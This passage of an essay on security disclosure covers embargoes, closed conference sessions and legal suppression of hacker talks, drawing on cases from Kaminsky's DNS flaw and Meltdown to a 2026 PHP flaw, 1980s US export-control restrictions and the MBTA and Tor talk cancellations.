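The same programme gives attackers a hint weeks before the talk. A vaguer title gives away less, but it may not attract the hospital staff who need to hear the talk.

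Since July 2025, Project Zero has published a hint of this kind on purpose. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor received the report, which product is affected, and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025), who announced the policy for Project Zero, explains that a supplier's patch for a component does not protect users until the company that uses the component has built the patch into its own product and users have installed the update. With early notice, that company knows to expect a patch and ask about it.

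Schneier has mixed feelings about the change. The notice contains no technical details, and naming a product as large as an operating system barely narrows an attacker's search. For a small product such as Ines's pump, the same notice would be a much better clue, especially to someone who can have an AI agent search the code.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. An attacker could insert false entries that sent anyone who typed in a bank's address to a fake site. Many vendors' DNS software had the flaw, so a patch from any one vendor would have alerted attackers to the flaw in all the others' software.

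On 31 March, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Nothing had leaked by then, although engineers at many companies had known about the flaw for more than three months.

The patch made forging entries harder in general, so studying it didn't immediately reveal which method of forgery Kaminsky had found. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public for about a month, until his talk at Black Hat on 6 August.

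This second embargo lasted thirteen days. Kaminsky had privately briefed a few experts to win them over after they doubted that the flaw was new, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano. On 21 July, Thomas Dullien, a researcher better known as Halvar Flake, published a nearly correct guess without having been briefed. He objected to the request for silence because it would mislead people about how easily an attacker could work out the flaw. Matasano accidentally posted the full explanation it had prepared for the day the details became public. The firm removed the post within minutes and apologised, but others had already copied it. Two days later, a working exploit was available in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking computers.

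The large group that had patches to finish kept the secret. The leak came from a firm that Kaminsky had briefed to settle its doubts. Internet providers that had not yet installed the patch lost about two weeks of preparation time. Kaminsky still gave his talk to a packed room.

### Meltdown and Spectre, 2018

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in how processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. They let one program read another's secrets, and together they affected nearly every modern computer. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers found them independently in the following months.

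Project Zero's normal deadline would have expired on 30 August. Because changes to processors and operating systems take so long, those who knew agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. They never published a full list of who knew, but the group included at least Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, the three chipmakers and a number of Linux developers.

The embargo was especially hard for the Linux developers to keep, because they normally write and discuss their code in public. They presented the Meltdown fix as a general security improvement, but it slowed computers down and they were adding it in an unusual hurry, so outsiders began to wonder why. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and gave a technical reason that pointed towards the flaw. The technology news site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors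 on 2 January. The companies published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned and 216 days after the first report.

The embargo failed because outsiders could see the repair, not because anyone leaked a secret document. It had also left out many people who needed to prepare. The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, heard about the flaws only in late December, and the US government's computer emergency team learned of them from the news.

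### An embargo that held

On the day Meltdown became public, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven reported a related flaw, Foreshadow, to Intel. A second team reported it three weeks later. In May 2018 the German magazine *c't* reported that more flaws of this family would follow, but nobody published how Foreshadow worked before the fixes came out. Intel and the affected software companies published those fixes on 14 August, 223 days after the first report, and the researchers presented the work that week at the USENIX Security conference in Baltimore.

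Meltdown's embargo failed, but Foreshadow's held even though it was slightly longer and also involved several large companies. An important reason was probably that the Linux developers prepared the Foreshadow fix on an encrypted private mailing list. The fix was also less noticeable because people already expected further changes to how operating systems handled processors.

### PHP2Shell, 2026

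About 70% of websites run on PHP. Under the right conditions, the two flaws known as PHP2Shell could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed one of the underlying problems in 2024, two years before the embargo, while fixing something else. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes on many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus, was short of people, and knew of no practical attack. As a result, the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

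On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. Fixing the problem became the Foundation's top priority. The repair changed 390 files and was finished on 18 October, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The holders planned to publish on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report.

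Many organisations had to know before then. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project publishes only source code, which others turn into the versions people install. These distributors and large cloud hosts needed the fix early. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), said close to 100 vendors took part.

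#### How it leaked

The embargoed information became public in stages on 20 and 21 October. At about 15:00 UTC on the 20th, the two CVE numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The Foundation then moved the release forward by one day. It could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

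Around 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. It soon deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation believes this sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

One early post came from petecooper, a user of the Hacker News forum, who later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (2026), petecooper had heard about the flaws from a contact, wanted to alert people who update PHP on a fixed schedule, and did not know about any embargo. If so, someone had passed on the news without mentioning the embargo.

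The security firm watchTowr knew the embargo date. In a public post, it wrote that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday", confirmed that the flaws were real, and gave both CVE numbers. Daubois, who works on PHP's security team, blames the early release on "several people who chose not to wait". That criticism seems fair to watchTowr but harsh on petecooper, and Calif's video was a mistake.

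Defenders lost more than a day of preparation because of the leak. French public bodies, the Dutch cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna were among the organisations that took websites offline. Daubois adds that much of the advice was misleading. The setting people most often recommended protected against only one of the two flaws, and none of the articles he read mentioned the security team's preferred stopgap for the other.

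#### Chainguard's early fix

Chainguard, which sells secure, ready-made versions of open-source software, had received the PHP patch in advance. It published fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, a little over six hours before everyone else. Anyone could then compare them with the old versions and work out what had changed.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in a post that Barnes describes. One of the original researchers had told Chainguard on 16 October that a PHP disclosure was coming. Lorenc says the company found the flaw itself that night, using an AI model and a basic prompt, and received the full details the next day. By the evening of the 20th, much about the flaw was already public, and Lorenc says several security vendors in the group had confirmed attacks. Disclosure guidelines allow early release when attacks are confirmed. Chainguard also made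 its fixed versions available to everyone, not only to paying customers.

Adermann replied that nobody had confirmed a working exploit and that vendors had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit". He also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, whereas Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Neither says exactly who was told or when.

Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that an embargo could never last if probing were enough to end it. Adermann wrote the Foundation's statement, so he has an obvious interest in the dispute, but later evidence supports what he said about the exploits. Lorenc's best point is that his company found the flaw quickly, and a criminal might have done the same. That was a good reason to ask all the holders to publish sooner, but a weaker one for a single holder to publish alone while the others' customers had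 no fix. Even so, there is no evidence that the early versions helped anyone attack successfully.

#### Whether attacks came before the patch

Reports about this conflict, partly because companies use the word "exploitation" for both failed attempts and successful break-ins.

People certainly tried to exploit the flaws before the patch came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and several sources tried the flaws on them from about 02:00 that morning (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request to one of its decoys at 21:57 on 20 October. All of these came after the first leak.

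Amazon also reported an attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak. An attack that early would be more serious, because it would suggest that somebody had stolen the details or found the flaw independently. The request came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, which Amazon took as a sign of an attacker. But security researchers use such services too, and several companies were testing the flaw that weekend, so it is hard to tell from this one report whether the request was an attack.

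The evidence for successful attacks before the patch is much weaker. The PHP team had found no working exploit when it released the patch. Two days later, dozens of experts told Recorded Future News that none of the attempts had succeeded (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). The security firm Sophos had announced a successful attack, then retracted the claim. Many of the circulating exploits worked only under laboratory conditions.

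GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records the first confirmed break-in on its decoys on 28 October, a week after the patch. Unlike OffSeq's, these decoys were vulnerable, so they could show whether an attack worked. But a skilled attacker with a secret exploit would probably have used it on a chosen target, where no decoy would have detected it. Most likely, people tried to exploit the flaws before the patch and failed, but a few attacks may have succeeded unnoticed.

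Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concludes that the embargo "largely held" and that coordinated disclosure worked, with some luck. That is reasonable for the exploit, which stayed out of general circulation, but the embargo did not keep the date or the existence of the flaws secret. On 19 November, PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

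### The case for publishing at once

Supporters of *full disclosure* think a finder should publish everything immediately. The practice spread in the 1990s through mailing lists such as Bugtraq, largely because vendors ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them.

Supporters of immediate disclosure argue that attackers may already know about a flaw, and that a hospital can unplug affected pumps without waiting for a patch. Publicity also makes vendors work faster. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues studied vendors' behaviour in the 2000s and found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public.

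Embargoes also favour insiders, because whoever decides who gets the early warning usually chooses the organisations with the most users and the best contacts. Large cloud companies, for example, could prepare for Meltdown while smaller competitors knew nothing about it.

The two-year delay over PHP gives this side some support. No outsider had set a deadline in 2024, so the team did not have to settle its disagreement by any particular date. But the team did not yet know that an attack was practical, so it is unclear how much attention an announcement would have received.

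### The case for waiting

The same flaw shows why waiting can be worthwhile. If Calif had published its attack on 11 August, most of the web would have been exposed for ten weeks while PHP's developers wrote the fix. Few organisations could have taken their websites offline for that long, the way a hospital can unplug a pump.

Publication also attracts attackers very quickly. Prince said that Cloudflare saw attempts rise to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the PHP announcement and to hundreds of thousands within two hours. Many of the attackers didn't need to understand the flaw because they were copying tools that others had posted. If the patch is ready, defenders at least have something to install when the attacks begin.

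An embargo does less for those who are slow to install the fix. On 22 October, the day after its release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on fixed ones. The embargo also gave Cloudflare and others time to write firewall rules, which may have protected some of the 41 million.

Most security researchers now accept an embargo with a deadline, though they disagree about how long it should last. A deadline addresses the main complaint about vendors by preventing them from delaying disclosure indefinitely, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about insiders, which gets worse with a longer embargo.

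The right length for an embargo also depends on how long the finding is likely to stay secret. Ninety days is reasonable if the finder is far ahead of everyone else, but harder to defend if two teams report the same problem on the same day, as happened with PHP.

### Publishing early for attention

Security firms sell their expertise, and being first to discuss a famous flaw is good advertising. Critics complain that this tempts firms to publish before defenders are ready.

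In March 2018, the Israeli firm CTS Labs announced flaws in AMD's processors after giving the company less than a day's notice. CTS Labs had prepared a website, a video and catchy names for the flaws, and it stated in a legal notice that it might have a financial interest in the companies it discussed. It left out the technical details, and AMD confirmed that the flaws were real. But AMD had no time to prepare a patch, so the notice didn't help its customers.

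PHP2Shell revived the complaint. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response for the PHP Foundation, told Barnes that it is "a rough sell" to claim to work on security while leaving most people exposed. He also checked several screenshots of supposed exploits on social media and found that the exploits worked only on specially altered software. The people who posted them got attention, and defenders lost time checking whether the attacks were real.

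Firms' motives are hard to prove. When watchTowr confirmed the flaws, rumours were already spreading, and a reliable statement that the danger was real could help an administrator decide whether to stay up that night. The confirmation also brought the firm a good deal of publicity. A useful test is whether a firm gave defenders something new that they could act on. Chainguard passes because it released a fix, though the fix also gave attackers something to study.

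Other holders of a finding can do little to punish a firm that publishes it early. They can leave the firm out of the next embargo, but then its customers won't have a patch ready when that embargo ends.

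## Closed tracks and unrecorded rooms: limiting who hears it

Embargoes, TLP labels and the Chatham House Rule all depend on listeners keeping a promise. A *closed track* restricts who may attend its sessions, so fewer people have to keep that promise.

Unlike an embargo, a closed track sets no date for the finding to become public. If Ines explains her infusion-pump exploit under a ninety-day embargo, every hospital can read about it on day ninety-one. If she explains it in a closed session with no further agreement, hospitals that had no one in the room may never hear of it, even if everyone follows the rules. She could brief hospital security staff privately while the manufacturer writes a patch and give a public talk afterwards, but she would have to arrange that talk separately.

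### A queue, an invitation or a membership

Some closed rooms admit almost anyone but ban recording. A hacker collective called 303 first ran Skytalks in 2008, at DEF CON 16, without company sponsors. *Skytalks at DEF CON 27* (Dark Tangent, 2019) says cameras and recording are banned for the speakers' safety. An attendee writing for the software company IronCore Labs remembers masked, anonymous speakers describing real security incidents. A forum user lists "name-and-shame rants" among the attractions (number6, 2022, *303 Skytalks*).

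Skytalks now runs at BSides Las Vegas, a smaller conference in the same week. BSides Las Vegas' *Skytalks* (2026) requires attendees to have a conference badge, a face mask and a token for the particular talk, and to put all electronics away. Staff hand out the tokens once or twice a day, first come, first served. The rules don't screen attendees by identity or motive, so a vendor's lawyer or an intelligence officer can queue for a token like anyone else.

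The ban on recording still limits how much detail listeners can pass on. A listener could easily remember that a certain pump accepts commands from strangers, but few people could reproduce a page of code from memory. It is less clear what listeners may repeat. BSides describes the room as both "off the record" and under "Chatham house rules", and only the second would let them publish what they heard.

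DEF CON's evening policy lounges are also off the record, but they exist mainly for conversation. DEF CON wants hackers and researchers to talk to policymakers before governments make decisions about technology, and it offers the lounges as a more intimate setting for those talks. They suit officials discussing tentative opinions better than researchers disclosing exploits.

Black Hat screens the audience for its CISO Summit, a one-day meeting for chief information security officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computer security. According to Black Hat (2025), its management reviews every application and turns away journalists and, unless they are sponsors, people from companies that sell security products. That year's sponsors included CrowdStrike, Darktrace and Sophos, which all sell such products, so vendors could apparently attend by paying for sponsorship.

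Black Hat (2026) promised "confidential conversation" at the next summit, but the 2025 summit ran under the Chatham House Rule, so the attendees Black Hat had selected could repeat what they heard. The same rule applied at an invitation-only meeting for senior people from government, defence and infrastructure. Black Hat's *Cyber War Forum at BH USA* (2026) shows that 63 people signed up for that meeting.

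The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body that fights spam and other online abuse, restricts who can attend its meetings and forbids attendees to share anything from them outside the membership. Attendees may post about a session only if the organisers have approved it in advance and show a slide that says so. Even then, they may name only people and companies that the group's official accounts have already named. The group also bans Wireshark, a program that captures network traffic, from its meeting network.

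The conduct policy that M3AAWG (2026) approved in August sets penalties ranging from a warning to expulsion and a call to the offender's employer. The policy is about harassment, not leaks, but it lets the group remove anyone for any reason.

### Unpublished science

Scientists used off-the-record rooms long before hackers did. Gordon Research Conferences are specialised meetings where researchers discuss new work. *Frontiers of Science* traces their off-the-record policy back at least to the 1937 programme. Under the conferences' *Policies*, every talk, poster and discussion is a private communication from the person who made it. Attendees may not record, photograph, quote or post about it without that person's written consent, and the organisers ask them not to mention the conference in their papers. Guests may not enter the sessions, and applicants need at least a bachelor's degree in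 science or engineering, or an equivalent.

This rule covers content as well as names, so it would bind Ines's listeners more tightly than the Chatham House Rule. But it is meant to let researchers show early results and shaky theories to critical colleagues, and the organisers encourage the researchers to publish later under their own names. The rule does little to stop a rival from trying the same experiment afterwards. Staff take reasonable steps to prevent recording and photography, but speakers are responsible for protecting their own intellectual property.

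### San Diego, August 1982

Governments sometimes restrict a meeting that its organisers wanted to keep open. US export-control laws cover technical information as well as goods, so explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. In early 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration barred scientists from the Soviet Union and its allies from two computer conferences in California, according to *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982).

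Organisers had some guidance on how to avoid this. The magazine Physics Today reported in 1981 that the Commerce Department considered a meeting open if anyone could attend and the material had appeared, or would appear, in the open literature. But officials added that they might consider other factors.

In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held its annual symposium in San Diego, attended by scientists from 30 countries, including four Russians. Hours before the start, the Commerce Department warned the organisers by telegram that some talks might break export rules. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* describes how Defense Department officials then called participants individually to a hotel room and asked whether the department had paid for the work and whether the speaker had obtained clearance for the paper.

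One engineer from an industrial laboratory said that the officials never asked for a withdrawal, but the engineer withdrew after considering the penalties for breaking export law. Others received orders to withdraw. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two papers on research that the government had funded but not classified. Sakai told Ackland and Atlas that everything in them came from either the open literature or the group's own experiment.

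Accounts differ on how many papers were withdrawn. The National Academies' *Restricted Classes and Conferences*, which calls San Diego the "first major incident", gives 100 of 700. Ackland and Atlas report more than 90 of some 500, while Physics Today counted more than 150 of 626. Some of the gap may come from papers that authors withdrew on their own out of fear.

Defense Department officials defended the decision and its timing. James Freeman, a spokesman, said that most of the papers contained information useful for designing military equipment, and that many authors had submitted their papers for review only two or three weeks before the meeting. Stephen Bryen, a senior official, told Ackland and Atlas that the action had averted "a significant security disaster".

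That is hard to believe of the whole batch. In *What price security?* (1983), Dale Corson expected many of the papers to be cleared after all and published in the proceedings. If he was right, the department kept those papers from four Russians at the conference even though the Soviet Union could later read them in print. A proper review might have identified the few that mattered, but nobody could do one in a hotel room on the morning of the conference.

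In a smaller case the following February, two engineering societies invited three experts to New Orleans to discuss military uses of optical fibres. The Army labelled one paper sensitive and its author withdrew it. The other two speakers then withdrew theirs, and the organisers cancelled the session. Physics Today reports that Hughes Aircraft was displaying a fibre-optic guidance system with a possible use in anti-tank missiles in the exhibition hall nearby, and that the Army command that had objected to the paper never complained about the display.

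### Proof of citizenship

Limiting who could attend a talk was an alternative to cancelling it. In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another meeting of the same optical society, in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*, authors could not present some of them at all, and could present the others only if foreign citizens were kept out.

Some of these sessions were large. The National Academies' list includes a January 1985 conference on composite materials with more than 500 attendees, all of whom had to submit proof of US citizenship. This requirement excluded foreigners, but it still left hundreds of people who could repeat what they heard.

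The Pentagon's best argument for restrictions was that Soviet agencies used conferences to collect technology. *Controls on Sensitive Research* (1986) summarises a Defense Department report on about 35 conferences that the Soviet Union had targeted in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to that report, the Soviets estimated that what they learned there saved their military research about 100 person-years of work. That is about three person-years per conference, a real but modest gain for a superpower.

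Corson had chaired a National Academies panel on the question, whose members included former defence and intelligence officials. Six members received briefings at the highest level of secrecy. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a damaging amount of American technology, but found that open scientific communication was a minor route compared with purchases and spying. Asked about claims of a large outflow from universities, Corson said there was "simply no evidence for that" (quoted in the 1982 press report *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*).

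The presidents of twelve scientific and engineering societies told the defense secretary that they would not sponsor closed or restricted sessions. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) reports that twelve associations pledged to leave papers unpresented rather than screen their audiences. Other societies were more willing to compromise. In a survey that Raloff (1986) describes in *AAAS Survey*, one society that allowed restricted sessions reasoned that sharing technology with some people was better than sharing it with none.

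President Reagan partly settled the argument in September 1985 with a directive that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that agencies should classify any results they needed to control. Existing laws stayed in force, however, so export controls could still restrict an unclassified talk.

Restricted sessions therefore continue, and the current rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016). US and Canadian government officials may hear unclassified export-controlled material for official purposes. Other citizens and residents of those countries must be covered by a signed agreement on military technical data, and foreign representatives need an export licence or other legal authorisation. Organisers must control who enters. If a society refuses to do this, the department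 may hold its own restricted meeting on the same topic at the same location.

In the 1987 version of these rules, the Department of Defense also moved discussions earlier, telling everyone involved to begin them at least six months before a meeting. JANNAF (2025), which runs US conferences on rocket propulsion, still uses a clearance form to ask authors to choose a statement on who may receive the paper and print that statement on the first page.

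### What vetting achieves, and whom it leaves out

With vetting, organisers know who heard a finding. It also tends to fill the room with people who have a job, a membership or a future invitation to lose. But organisers can check an attendee's passport or employer much more easily than their intentions.

Each test also excludes people who could help. Suppose Ines presents her exploit at a session for US citizens, and the engineer who wrote the pump's software is German. The engineer can't attend unless somebody obtains a licence, but an American who plans to sell the exploit can. Tomas might get into a meeting for security chiefs, but the technician who would disconnect the pumps would not, and a small clinic may have no security chief to send. Inviting people by reputation excludes talented newcomers because the organisers haven't heard of them yet.

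Gordon Research Conferences avoid one of these problems by forbidding discrimination based on citizenship. The degree requirement would still exclude a self-taught hacker, who might be the best person to judge Ines's exploit.

### The wiretappers' ball

One well-documented leak came from ISS World, a closed, vetted conference where police and intelligence officials meet companies that sell surveillance equipment. People in the trade call it "the wiretappers' ball". In 2009 Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who had recently joined the US Federal Trade Commission, used that affiliation to get in with a hidden recorder, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Christopher Soghoian*.

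Soghoian recorded an executive at the phone company Sprint describing a website through which police could request customers' locations. The site had received 8 million requests in about a year. Soghoian published the recording that December. Sprint objected that critics had misread the figure, eWeek reported, and the conference organiser complained about copyright. Soghoian took the audio down, but the figure was already public.

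The organisers had apparently checked that Soghoian worked for the government, which he did, but they learned nothing from this about what he planned to do. Many people would also say that the public deserved to know about the website. That is much harder to argue for an exploit that could change a patient's dose.

Outsiders know about this leak because Soghoian wanted them to. Someone who took Ines's exploit from a closed room to use or sell it would keep quiet, so years without a reported leak are weak evidence that a room is secure. If criminals attacked the pumps a month after her talk, they might have learned of the flaw from a listener or found it themselves. The Pentagon could name the conferences the Soviet Union had targeted because it had learned what Soviet planners were asking for, but few conference organisers have an intelligence service to help them.

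Organisers can give each attendee a slightly different copy of a document to improve the chances of tracing a leak. Dragos did something similar when it put a different secret in each prompt. This method does not work for a spoken remark that everyone heard.

### Fewer people to check it or fix it

The strongest objections to closure in the 1980s were that it harmed the country that imposed it. The Los Angeles Times argued that the Soviet Union could usually get the information elsewhere, while other American scientists could not. It quoted Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and was a reliable Pentagon ally. Teller pointed out that the Soviet Union had overtaken the US in nuclear weapons, the field with the most secrecy, but lagged far behind in electronics, which had little. The comparison is suggestive, though the two fields differ in many other ways.

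Corson's panel called its alternative "security by accomplishment". The panel accepted that rivals would learn from open American research, and relied on American industry and the military to turn new results into technology faster than those rivals could.

That is a good argument for leaving a whole field open, but a weaker one for publishing a single exploit. Hospitals cannot outpace an attacker who already has a working method, and one competent team is enough to write the patch. Ines could reasonably speak in a closed room if that team is there.

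She also needs someone in the closed session who can tell her if she is wrong. The attack might work only on the second-hand pump she bought for testing, because a previous owner had changed its settings. If the talk were open, an engineer who had serviced hundreds of these pumps might notice. If nobody in the closed session does, sixty hospitals could disconnect working pumps, and the engineer would have no recording or paper in which to find the mistake.

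## When companies, courts or police stop a talk

Most of the limits described so far depend on agreement. Ines labels her infusion-pump exploit or accepts an embargo, and her listeners promise to respect the label or embargo. The Pentagon officials in San Diego in 1982 imposed theirs, and companies, courts and police have since imposed limits on speakers at hacker conferences.

### Sklyarov's arrest, 2001

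In July 2001 Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, spoke at DEF CON about weaknesses in the security of Adobe's electronic books. The FBI arrested him at his Las Vegas hotel as he was leaving for home. He had allegedly helped write a program that removed the books' restrictions on copying and printing. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold the program through an American website. Prosecutors charged him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans supplying tools to get around copy protection.

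The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped with Sklyarov's defence but accepted that he was arrested because of the software, not the talk (EFF, 2002). However, the trip to DEF CON had brought him to the United States, where police could arrest him.

Adobe had reported the program to the FBI, but nobody tried to stop the talk, so it went ahead. Adobe withdrew its support for the case within days of the arrest. Sklyarov spent three weeks in custody and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for testimony. A year later a jury found ElcomSoft not guilty on all counts (EFF, *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case*, 2002). Even so, the company gave up selling the program (Porterfield, *Russian software firm found innocent in copyright violation trial*, 2002).

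### Lynn and Cisco, 2005

Michael Lynn worked for a security firm, Internet Security Systems (ISS), and had found a way to take control of Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but Lynn thought the company had done too little to persuade customers to install the fix. ISS approved his talk for Black Hat, then withdrew its approval shortly before the conference and made him pick another topic.

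Cisco had workers tear 20 pages out of the printed programme and ordered 2,000 CDs destroyed, according to a news report quoted in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (Schneier, 2005). Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the original talk anyway.

Cisco and ISS sued the same day. They claimed copyright in the slides and in fragments of Cisco's code, and alleged theft of trade secrets and breach of Lynn's NDA with ISS. Lynn's lawyer, Granick (2005), considered the case weak. In *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*, she doubted that any court would let a company treat a product flaw as a trade secret, and compared it to a carmaker hiding the fact that its cars explode when hit from behind. Lynn settled within 24 hours because the terms mostly required things he was willing to do anyway, and the companies would drop the lawsuit in return. He and Black Hat accepted a court order barring them from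 circulating the slides, video or code any further.

By then the companies could no longer contain the slides. According to CRN's *Cisco Threatens Web Site That Leaked Exploit Presentation*, all 35 were on Cryptome, a website that publishes leaked documents, two days after the talk. ISS sent legal threats to people who hosted copies. The companies had more success with the official video. In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Black Hat's founder, Moss (2005), wrote that they had wiped every copy the conference held.

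The slides did not include a working exploit. Granick, who was not a neutral source, says that Cisco employees who examined Lynn's material could not build one from it. Moss, whose conference the companies had sued, claimed that customers had patched thousands of routers because of the talk, but gave no source for the figure.

### The Boston transit cards, 2008

Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to show at DEF CON how to forge tickets for Boston's subway. Their announcement began by offering "free subway rides for life". They asked their professor for help contacting the transit agency, the MBTA, but did not reach it until a week later, on 31 July, ten days before the talk. They met an MBTA police officer and an FBI agent on 4 August and left believing the matter was settled.

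The agency sued the students on Friday 8 August, two days before their talk. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), it asked the court to forbid them from handing out tools or information that would help people defeat the fare system, and even from saying in public that the system's security was compromised. It also wanted the students to give its engineers enough detail to repeat the attacks and fix the flaws.

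In *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al*, the judge granted part of the request on the Saturday, barring the students from providing any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the system (Woodlock, 2008). The students cancelled the talk.

DEF CON had already given the slides to every attendee, and the agency had attached the slides and the students' confidential report to its public court filing, leaving only the students' software private. According to The Tech's *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008), the slides and report contained enough detail to repeat the attack on the paper tickets. The students had intended to leave some of that detail out of the talk. Wilson pointed out that week, in *MIT Presentation on Subway Hack Leaks Out* (2008), that the lawsuit had therefore revealed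 more than the talk would have.

On 19 August a second judge lifted the order and refused the agency's request to extend it by five months. The agency had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, which bans the "transmission" of harmful code. The first judge had thought a conference talk could count as transmission, but the second thought the law probably covered sending code to a computer, not describing a flaw to an audience.

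Ten days was very little warning for a transit system that could not fix the problem by downloading a patch. Dan Kaminsky, who gave his own talk on DNS that week, told The Tech that the students could have handled the disclosure more gracefully, but that the agency should have asked for time before suing. The students and the agency were working together on the fare cards by the end of the year.

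### The Tor talk, 2014

Tor is a network that hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through volunteers' computers. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which also runs the disclosure coordinator CERT/CC, were due to explain at Black Hat 2014 how to identify Tor's users cheaply. In July the university's lawyers told the organisers that nobody had approved the material for public release, SecurityWeek reported, and Black Hat dropped the talk.

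Tor's developers had not asked for the talk to be cancelled, and they complained in *On the recent Black Hat 2014 Talk Cancellation* (Tor Project, 2014) that they never received the slides. They had spent months trying to get information from the researchers and eventually got a few hints. These led them to a group of relays that had joined the network on 30 January and were apparently trying to unmask people who ran or visited hidden websites. The developers removed the relays on 4 July.

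Dingledine, the project's co-founder, believed by 21 July that he understood the attack, but he waited for the researchers to answer his email (*Cancelled black hat talk*, 2014). On 30 July he gave up waiting and released fixes and a public warning.

The cancellation kept the talk from the public, but the people who could repair Tor had worked out enough without it. Some details stayed secret much longer. In 2016 a court order in a drug case confirmed that the US Defense Department had funded the research and that the research had identified the defendant's internet address, which the FBI then obtained from the university by subpoena. The judge also ordered that the defence should receive no further details of the method, according to Motherboard's *Brian Farrell*. Silence about the talk had also spared the university from answering some awkward questions. Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT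 researchers attacking Tor?* (2014) asked what data the researchers had collected and who now had it.

### Two delays that held

Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the network equipment company Juniper, planned to make a cash machine pay out money on stage at Black Hat in 2009. A cash machine manufacturer objected that its customers were not yet protected, and Juniper pulled the talk about a month beforehand. The method did not leak. Jack moved to another firm and gave the talk at Black Hat in 2010, using machines from two manufacturers that had both had time to issue fixes. He said the extra year had let him do more research. The delay worked much like an embargo, but it was his employer's decision rather than his own.

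The second case concerned a chip that Volkswagen and many other carmakers used in their car keys. An immobiliser stops the car from starting unless it detects the right chip. Three researchers at universities in Britain and the Netherlands had found weaknesses in the chip. They told its manufacturer in late 2012, about nine months before they were due to publish at the USENIX Security conference.

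"Dismantling Megamos Crypto" described weaknesses in a chip used in car immobilizers. Volkswagen asked the researchers to leave out the chip's secret algorithm. They refused, and in June 2013 the High Court in London barred publication until a full trial. The judge accepted that academic freedom mattered but gave more weight to the risk of car theft, and to the chance that the researchers had obtained the algorithm from someone who had no right to it. After long negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

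The order kept the paper out of print for two years, but whether it protected cars is less clear. The researchers had extracted the algorithm from a key-programming tool that had been on sale since 2009, so thieves with enough skill could have done the same. Owners could not download a fix because the weakness was in the hardware. The delay mainly gave manufacturers time to choose a better chip for new models, while owners of existing cars did not learn what was wrong with their vehicles.

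### Whether suppression backfires

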